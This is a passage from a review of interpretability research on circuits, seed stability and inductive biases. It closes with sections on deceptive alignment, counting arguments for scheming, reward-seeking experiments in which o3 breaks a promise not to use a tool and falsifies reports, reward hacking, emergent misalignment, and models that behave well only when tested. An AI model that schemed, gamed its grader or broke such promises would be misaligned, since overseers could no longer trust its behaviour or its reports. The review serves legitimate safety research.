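They first mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding, in which a model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the model handles the two tasks differently. But a circuit extracted from an equal mixture of the tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, as well as or better than the separate circuits on their own tasks. Only 28% of its connections belonged to both separate circuits, which shows that a faithful circuit can combine two different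 mechanisms.

The same thing can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. One of the tasks was indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John thanked" with "Mary". The team extracted a circuit for each variant and tested whether it still worked on a related one.

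| Task | Circuits work both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In 93 of the 136 pairs (68%), at least one circuit failed on the other variant. In one Qwen model, a circuit found with questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, but the failure rate is still 57% without them. In most of the pairs with a failure, only one circuit failed. This is ambiguous evidence of separate mechanisms, because one circuit may contain everything in the other plus some extra parts. The seven pairs in which both circuits failed are better evidence.

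Makou and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about copying. They kept the task fixed and changed only how common the tokens were in the training text. Circuits for rare tokens were larger and used different connections, yet circuits from one frequency band generally worked on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small Transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and the tests correctly found two mechanisms. In the copying task, the tests could still have missed differences of up to about one to three percentage points of accuracy.

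The two studies agree on copying tasks. Sequence completion is one, and all nine of its pairs worked both ways. The failures came from tasks where Rai and colleagues changed the structure of the prompt, such as the number of people or the position of the object in question. In both studies, the overlap between two circuits was a poor guide to whether they worked both ways. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that did and 0.55 for pairs that worked only one way. So researchers have to run a circuit on new variants of a task to find out how much of the behaviour it covers. They also have to run only the connections they selected. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, a common shortcut, could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

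A circuit that covers the whole behaviour may still fit several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained MLPs small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which is PARITY on two bits. An algorithm for XOR might check that at least one bit is 1 and that the bits are not both 1, or it might look separately for the strings 10 and 01. These algorithms give the same answers but compute different intermediate values. An experimenter can try to tell them apart by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm and the matching activity in the network, then comparing the outputs.

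Two candidate algorithms passed this kind of test perfectly in the same network, and each fitted in more than one place. Many circuits also reproduced the network's answers without error, and the neurons in a single circuit could be interpreted in several consistent ways. XOR has only four possible inputs, which makes it hard to tell algorithms apart, so richer tasks may narrow the choice. The paper considers accepting any explanation that predicts a network's behaviour or helps to control it. That may be enough for controlling one network, but it is a problem for a claim about bias, because nobody can tell which algorithm training favoured if the network passes the test for two rivals.

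### From one network to other seeds

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested whether networks with the same architecture and training data learn the same attention heads. They trained small language models in 26 configurations, with 50 random seeds for each configuration of two, four or eight layers and 5 for each configuration of twelve. For each head in a network, they recorded its attention pattern on 100 prompts, found the most similar head in the same layer of each other network, and averaged these similarities. A score of 1 means that every other network has a head in that layer with the same attention pattern.

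In an eight-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Deeper models had a larger dip in the middle layers. In later layers, the less stable heads also tended to matter more to the model's predictions, although these correlations were small and noisy.

A score of 0.70 is an average similarity and does not mean that 70% of heads recur. The mask also sets a minimum score, because the first token can attend only to itself and so all heads agree at that position. This agreement counts for more in a short prompt, which may explain part of the sharp fall in stability that Bali and colleagues found as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

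Networks with dissimilar heads may still perform similar computations. The residual stream, to which every head adds its output, was more similar between networks trained from different seeds than the heads were. The team measured similarity differently for the stream, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that networks can distribute the same computation across their heads in different ways.

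A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so "head 2 in layer 4" doesn't identify the corresponding head in another network. Researchers therefore have to decide what would make two circuits the same. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five axes of correspondence and uses induction heads as an example.

| Axis | What two circuits have in common | Induction heads |
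|---|---|---|
| Functional | What they do | Present in models of many sizes |
| Developmental | When they form during training | Form at similar points |
| Positional | Their depth in the network | Similar relative depth |
| Relational | How they interact with other components | Rely on a head that attends to the previous token |
| Configurational | The shape or region they occupy in weight space | Trott knows of no test |

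Trott then measured the developmental and positional axes for heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. At every size, these heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly the best such head attended to the previous token, but much of that figure reflects the rise from low to high attention that all the networks shared. The heads' positions varied more, especially between sizes.

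Trott chose these heads because they are simple and useful enough to be likely to recur, so they may not be typical of circuits for tasks with several good solutions. Trott also notes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that the measurements record only where the heads attend. Finding out what the heads do would require intervening on them.

### How many seeds a claim needs

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit in the only network they have examined and wants to know the share p of seeds that would produce it. A standard 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, includes every value of p that satisfies

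|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of networks and p̂ is the share of them with the circuit. With one network, n = 1 and p̂ = 1, so the condition reduces to 1 − p ≤ 3.84p. Any value of p from 21% to 100% satisfies it. The formula is only approximate for so small a sample, and an exact method moves the lower limit down to 2.5%.

| Networks with the circuit | 95% interval for its frequency |
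|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 21% to 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 57% to 100% |
| 9 of 9 | 70% to 100% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 50 of 50 | 93% to 100% |

A small sample of networks can also miss a rival algorithm altogether. If one seed in ten produces the rival, a sample of five networks will miss it 59% of the time, and a sample of nine will miss it 39%. A researcher needs 29 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In the English-question experiments, for example, runs from a single setup did split into two clusters.

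Comparing two setups takes even more seeds. Suppose the circuit forms in 40 of 50 networks with one optimiser and in 30 of 50 with another. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 38. With the same rates but only 10 networks per optimiser, the interval would run from −19 to 59, so the experiment could not show whether the optimiser had any effect.

All these intervals are valid only if the seeds are a random sample from one fixed setup. Nine Pythia models trained on the same text with different seeds can show what usually results from that text and architecture, but not how much the result would vary with a different dataset or positional encoding.

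### From small models to large ones

Few groups can afford to train a large language model 50 times, so claims about large models often rest on small ones. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a way to test whether two models solve a task by the same method without first describing the method. They alter parts of a model that lie outside its circuit for the task, which should produce variants that still work in the same way. They then ask whether the model's internal activity is closer to that of its own variant than to that of the other model. If the two models use the same method, neither comparison should come out closer more often than the other. The score is

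congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|,

where n is the number of rounds and s counts the comparisons in which a model is closer to its own variant. Each round makes one comparison for each model. If both models are always closer to their own variants, s = 2n and the score is 0. If this happens half the time, s = n and the score is 1.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. Using 100 variants of each algorithm, they found that models sharing an algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, while sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01, so the score can distinguish a small difference in method from a large one.

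They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on indirect object identification. The average score was 0.73 among GPT-2 models and 0.92 among Pythia models, but only 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit across GPT-2 sizes and a different one across Pythia sizes. On this task, an explanation of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model should also apply to the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

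However, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that others had already found in these models to make the variants, so the method still requires finding a circuit in a large network. They also did not vary the seed at each size. Because GPT-2 and Pythia differ in both training data and design, we cannot tell from the comparison what led them to different solutions.

Researchers disagree about how fully anyone can explain a large model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components, which has proved difficult. The team now puts more weight on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it increasingly needs to investigate misbehaviour and partly because models do more of their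 reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, is more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that better tools can make most individual neurons in modern models understandable. In preliminary checks of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, about 90% of the neuron responses had one main job, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable. The percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even a complete list of these jobs would not show how neurons combine into an algorithm, or whether a model trained from another seed would learn the same one.

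To make a claim about inductive bias, researchers only have to understand a network well enough to tell which of several candidate algorithms it uses.

### Turning a circuit into a claim about bias

A circuit that appears in every seed and at every size may still not reflect a preference. The training data may rule out all the alternatives, or the architecture may be unable to carry them out. Researchers can test for a preference as follows:

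1. Name the rival algorithms that fit the training data.
2. Train many networks that differ only in their seeds.
3. Classify each network by the algorithm it uses.
4. Change one factor in the setup and see whether the share of each algorithm changes.
5. Use the classification to predict behaviour on inputs that played no part in it.
6. Repeat the test on larger models.

In their sorting experiments, Gatmiry and colleagues carried out every step but the last, using ablation to classify the networks and longer lists to test them.

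The list of rival algorithms is often incomplete. Researchers who sort every network into one of two categories will count any that use a third algorithm, or a mixture, as evidence for one of the two. For example, many of Zhong and colleagues' modular addition networks remained unexplained. A study should allow for networks that fit neither description and report how many there are. It should also check that the rivals have the same training loss, since even a small difference would mean that the data favour one of them.

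Discarding runs that fail to fit the data distorts estimates of how common a circuit is. Suppose 100 networks begin training, 50 fit the data, and 40 of those, but none of the others, contain the circuit. The circuit then appears in 80% of successful runs but 40% of all runs. The 80% figure measures how often successful training produces the circuit, not how easily training finds a solution at all. Choosing the network size or learning rate based on the final result can introduce a similar distortion.

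Classification can fail even more badly, because methods for explaining networks can find patterns where there are none. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the problem to a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner, and a standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had run many tests without correcting for false positives. Several popular methods for explaining neural networks likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting its uncertainty. Running the same classifier on untrained networks is a simple first check, and the searches for linear and hierarchical rules in the grammar experiments passed it.

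A high similarity score can also mislead. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared copies of a small Transformer, and of Pythia-70m, trained from different random seeds. It used sparse autoencoders, separate models that represent a network's activity with a few active features from a large set. About 98% of the features had a counterpart in the other copy that pointed in a similar direction. Yet an autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another's activity less accurately than predicting the average would. Rotating the activity with one fitted matrix restored nearly all the accuracy.

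McCann concludes that the networks compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates. But features in randomly rotated spaces should not point in similar directions, so the 98% match still needs an explanation. Whatever the explanation, the similarity score did not predict whether one network's features would work in another.

Errors in classification do not average out as the number of seeds grows. If p is the true share of networks with an algorithm, the share that the classifier reports is

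p × (detection rate) + (1 − p) × (false-positive rate).

Suppose a method detects an algorithm in 90% of the networks that use it and in 10% of those that don't. If the true shares of networks using the algorithm are 90% and 50% under two conditions, the measured shares will be 82% and 50%, so an effect of 40 percentage points shrinks to 32. An algorithm that no network uses will appear in 10% of them. Researchers can test the method on networks with a known algorithm, as Sun and Toneva did with their hand-written ones, to estimate these error rates and correct for them.

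Changing one factor isolates a cause only if nothing else changes with it. Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of networks with Adam and AdamW, and AdamW made the attention heads of the deeper models more consistent between seeds while hardly changing their perplexity. This is good evidence that the optimiser affects which internal solutions networks reach, but it does not identify an algorithm that AdamW favours, because networks could become more consistent by converging on any of several algorithms. A change can also make a solution impossible instead of weakening a preference for it, as constant attention did in the modular addition experiments.

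Predictions about new inputs help researchers choose between rival explanations only where those explanations predict different outputs. Even then, a network can use the expected algorithm and give the wrong answer for another reason, such as diluted attention on long strings. Researchers should therefore predict the kind of error as well as the accuracy, as Kawata and colleagues did for the positional shortcut.

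Tests on larger models usually change several other things too, including the training data, the tokeniser and the length of training, and they seldom cover more than a few seeds. Size can also change how a mechanism develops. In Trott's data, larger Pythia models formed previous-token heads earlier and faster than smaller ones, and their strongest previous-token heads put more attention on the previous token. A circuit missing from a small model partway through training might therefore still form later.

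Veitsman and colleagues came closest to connecting theory, circuits and behaviour in large models. They compared C-RASP's predictions with the behaviour of pretrained models and traced the gap between forward and backward copying to particular attention heads. They fine-tuned only one model, so it is unknown how often the same training would close the gap in others.

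## What inductive biases imply about the goals a trained model acquires

A model's goal, as used here, is an outcome that its choices tend to bring about across many situations. A model that shares its developers' goals and a model that only acts as if it did can earn the same score on every training example, so the data cannot determine which one training produces. Similarly, copying the first letter of "a a b" and copying its most frequent letter both give "a", so that example cannot show which rule a model learned. Evan Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, concluded that the outcome must depend on the inductive biases of training. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training because doing so helps it pursue some other goal later.

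The same ambiguity has appeared in simpler cases. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Moving the coin around during training fixes this, but it would not expose a deceptive model, which has learned that its developers want it to reach the coin and does so wherever the coin is.

### Simplicity and the path of training

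Hubinger compares three kinds of model, all of which understand what their developers want. The first has the developers' aims as its own. The second aims at whatever the developers want, and uses its knowledge of the world to identify what that is. The third, the deceptive model, has an unrelated long-term goal and works out that good behaviour will protect that goal.

If training favours short descriptions, a deceptive model has an advantage. Human aims are complicated, and a model that holds them directly has to store them as goals as well as facts. A model could instead store only a pointer to its knowledge of those aims, but the pointer has to be exactly right. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, and it can reuse reasoning skills that it needs anyway.

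Hubinger's other argument is about the order in which a model learns things. Early in training, the model's goals are rough stand-ins for the intended ones. If it comes to understand the training process before these goals have improved, it can score perfectly by acting as if it had the intended goals. Training then has no errors left to correct, so the wrong goals stay.

This second argument matters most if similar training runs can produce different models. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards thinking that they converge, citing grokking and Mingard's comparison of gradient descent with Bayesian sampling. Evidence against convergence came from a study in which copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, generalized very differently. Since then, the experiments on English questions and on sorting have also found that networks with the same data and architecture can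 learn different rules from different starting weights. These networks were small, but the results make it risky to assume that if one run produces a well-behaved model, the next will too.

### Counting goals

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out a counting argument. Almost any long-term goal that power would help achieve gives a model a reason to behave well in training as a way to gain power later, whereas relatively few goals lead a model to behave well for its own sake. If training is about equally likely to produce any of the goals that score well, it will probably produce a schemer, meaning a model that behaves well in order to gain power. Carlsmith put more trust in a looser version, which treats the large number of goals that lead to scheming as a reason to take it seriously, without assuming that they are all equally likely.

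Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize. The functions on seven bits illustrate their point well. Nearly all the functions that fit the training set do no better than chance on new strings, but trained networks do much better when the target is simple, because training is not equally likely to produce every function that fits.

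A defender of the argument can count parameter settings instead of goals, which amounts to using the prior over functions. The result then depends on each goal's prior probability as well as the number of goals. Suppose a thousand goals lead to scheming for every one that does not, and each extra bit of description halves a solution's prior probability. If scheming takes ten more bits, for the reasoning about when to play along, the factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cancels the advantage in numbers. If the aligned goal takes ten more bits instead, the odds in favour of scheming grow to about a million to one. Belrose and Pope are right that a count of goals alone does not determine how likely scheming is, but their reply does not show that scheming is unlikely, since that depends on the same unmeasured goal counts and description lengths.

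### Short programs and fast programs

Simplicity may also be the wrong measure. A deceptive model needs little storage for its goal, but it has to work out repeatedly that playing along with training is the best policy. A model that does the right thing directly can skip this reasoning. A preference for fast programs therefore counts against deception, even though a preference for short ones favours it.

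Whether training favors a deceptive program can depend on how strongly it prefers short programs and how strongly it prefers fast ones. For example, a deceptive program might have 100 bits and run for 8,000 steps, while a direct program has 110 bits and runs for 1,000. If a program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), the deceptive program is favored by 1,024 to 1. Dividing each weight by the running time reduces this to 128 to 1, so favoring the direct program would require a much heavier penalty on time.

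It is unclear how a Transformer's training trades description length against running time. A single pass through the network takes the same time whether or not the model uses every layer, so training doesn't directly reward finishing early. However, layers that a model uses for scheming are not available for the task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that a single goal for every context is simple, but that the extra reasoning a schemer needs may diminish during training.

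In Wang and colleagues' small-scale experiment on combining two facts, a lookup table answers in one step but has to store far more than the two-step circuit they found. The network learned the table first and the circuit much later, so neither the preference for fewer steps nor the preference for less storage held throughout training.

Nobody has made such a comparison for goals. It would require finding a goal inside a large model, measuring how much of the network it takes up, and doing the same for a different goal that produces the same behaviour. Singular learning theory can estimate the complexity of a whole policy, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that an agent in a grid world moved from simple, poor policies to complex, better ones. That measurement does not separate the complexity of the agent's goal from the complexity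 of its skill.

### Whose preferences does a model follow?

Reward-seeking is one alternative to the intended goal that researchers can already study experimentally. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries out answers, and an automated grader's scores determine which kinds of answer become more likely. A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model is indistinguishable from one that follows their intentions.

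Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards one style of code and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite style.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
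3. They gave both copies coding tasks and compared how often each used a given style.

If R is the rate at which a copy uses style f, G the grader and D the other party, the measure is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − R(G prefers the opposite, D prefers f).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The team conveyed the preferences through documents rather than stating them in a prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognize a test. They needed two parties with opposing preferences because models otherwise assumed everyone agreed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain style, and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

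To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On three other evaluations, it did so for two of the versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, possibly because the original model already did.

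The team then tested four stages of a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew as RL continued, while gaps between other parties changed much less. The gap clearly grew on two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed on the other two.

In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then found it could not finish its task without that tool. The documents now said that the grader rewarded one of two behaviors, finishing the task at any cost or being honest, and that OpenAI's leadership wanted the other.

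| Stage of RL | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

At the early stage, both sets of documents made the model break fewer promises than before, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. The differences between the two sets are therefore more informative than the rates themselves. A second test, on falsifying reports, also showed a small difference early in training and a large one late.

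Højmark and colleagues found that better absorption of the documents by later versions did not adequately explain the rise. But all four stages come from a single run, so the experiment can't show how often RL has this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, but did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why the results differ.

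Even in o3, reward-seeking may come from the training signal rather than from an inductive bias in the strict sense. If the grader sometimes rewards the wrong thing, reward-seeking earns more than following the developers' intentions, so training favours it. The two would earn the same reward under a perfect grader, and only an inductive bias could then determine which one the model learns. The experiment measures the combined effect of the training signal and inductive bias.

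Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking, in which a model gets high reward by means its developers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a boat in a racing game that collects points by spinning in circles, with no concept of reward. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may refrain from cheating on a coding test only because it expects the grader to notice, and might cheat if it thought nobody was checking. The two tendencies can still occur together. After training that taught gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, its average gap in the grader's favour on one style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points.

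### How RL changes the odds

RL can reinforce only what a model already tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that this applies to motives too, because exploration determines which motives the reward is applied to. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also studies how a model's state before RL affects the result, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

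*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) turns the starting point into a prediction, with an equation adapted from population genetics. In the simplest equation of this type,

log-odds of a behaviour after t steps = starting log-odds + c × g × t,

where g is the behaviour's advantage in reward and c is a constant that depends on the training method. Bayes' rule has the same form when written in logarithms, with the starting share as the prior. If the last term reaches 4.6, a behaviour that began in 1% of answers rises to 50%, while one that began in 0.01% rises only to 1%. The team fitted the constant on one run and then predicted the gains in separate components of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. Measurements from before RL also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

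If two motives lead to the same behaviour throughout training, neither has an advantage, so g in the equation is zero and training leaves their odds unchanged.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

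Training in more varied environments can favor reward-seeking over narrow habits, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose each update adds 0.01 to the log-weight of every strategy it rewards, and training lasts 1,000 updates. In a single environment, reward-seeking and a narrow habit that works there both gain 10, so a habit that began 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking stays 1,000 times as likely. If the updates are split evenly among ten environments, reward-seeking still gains 10, but a habit that works in only one of them gains 1. Reward-seeking then ends up about eight times as likely as the habit. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, also found that enough variety could make reward-seeking dominate even when its starting probability was very low.

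Kawata and colleagues found the same effect with induction heads, where varied gaps reduced the support for each positional shortcut. In that case the general rule was the one the researchers wanted, but "do what the developers intend" and "do what the grader rewards" are both general rules. Variety can make a model more likely to learn either of them instead of narrow habits, without favouring one over the other.

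### Broad changes from narrow training

Fine-tuning can also change a model far more broadly than its examples require. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code. Training on the same code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for it for a computer security class, so the effect depended on the apparent intention behind the code.

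In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why a model trained to write bad code also becomes harmful on other subjects by default. They trained a narrowly harmful model by penalizing changes to its answers on other subjects, then compared it with a broadly harmful one. The broad solution achieved a lower loss for the same size of weight change and was more robust to random disturbance. It also influenced the model's predictions for ordinary text more, which suggests that pretraining had already made the distinction between harmful and harmless characters important.

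Removing the broad change can be harder than it looks. In an interview summarized by Zershaaneh Qureshi, researcher Owain Evans describes models that seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests but became misaligned again when a prompt resembled the harmful training data. After training on harmful seafood recipes mixed with normal recipes for other food, one model misbehaved whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the prompt was unrelated to cooking.

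Good behaviour can also generalise beyond the training examples, depending on how developers teach it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on examples that closely resembled a test of fictional dilemmas. This improved the models' scores on that test but not their results in separate audits. Teaching a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its own misbehaviour on the test, although giving advice is a different task from acting. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped.

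One possible reason is that examples close to the test fit two rules, "behave well" and "behave well in situations like this", while advice about many kinds of problem fits the second rule badly. We cannot confirm this from the scores alone, because a model that had learned what graders look for might also score well. Broad transfer also does not seem to be the norm, since Lindsey reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

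### From bit strings to goals

The reason to apply the small experiments to goals is that the same kinds of cause keep appearing. Soligo and colleagues explain a broad change in character by its robustness to disturbance and the small changes to the weights it requires. These properties are closely related to the flatness and weight size in the theorems about PARITY. Starting weights, variety in the data and the order of learning affect which grammar rule a network adopts, and there is no obvious reason for them to stop mattering when the rules concern honesty.

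The opposing argument is that the measured biases are weak evidence about any particular goal. A bias towards low sensitivity, for example, does almost nothing to rule out rare betrayal. A function that returns 1 only when ten particular bits are all ones has an average sensitivity of 10 × 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.02. If an output of 1 means betraying the user, this function betrays the user on one input in 1,024. A function that never betrays the user has sensitivity 0, and FIRST, which Transformers learn easily, has sensitivity 1. Whether a large model treats being unobserved as one simple feature or as a complicated inference depends on what it learned in pretraining, and a prior measured on random networks contains no information about that.

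The second view is stronger for predictions about a specific goal. The small experiments are more useful as a guide to method, because they show the need to use many seeds, test on inputs where the rival rules disagree, and change one factor at a time.

Some alignment researchers therefore want to measure "generalization propensities" directly in language models. They would pair a narrow training signal with a test of some broader trait, as in the insecure code experiment, then change one part of the training, such as the pretraining data or how developers train the model's character, and see whether the trait changes. This could give developers what AISI calls levers of control without first needing a theory of Transformers that predicts honesty or scheming. The method works only if the test distinguishes between the rival goals, and a deceptive model that recognizes the test may behave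 well just to pass it.
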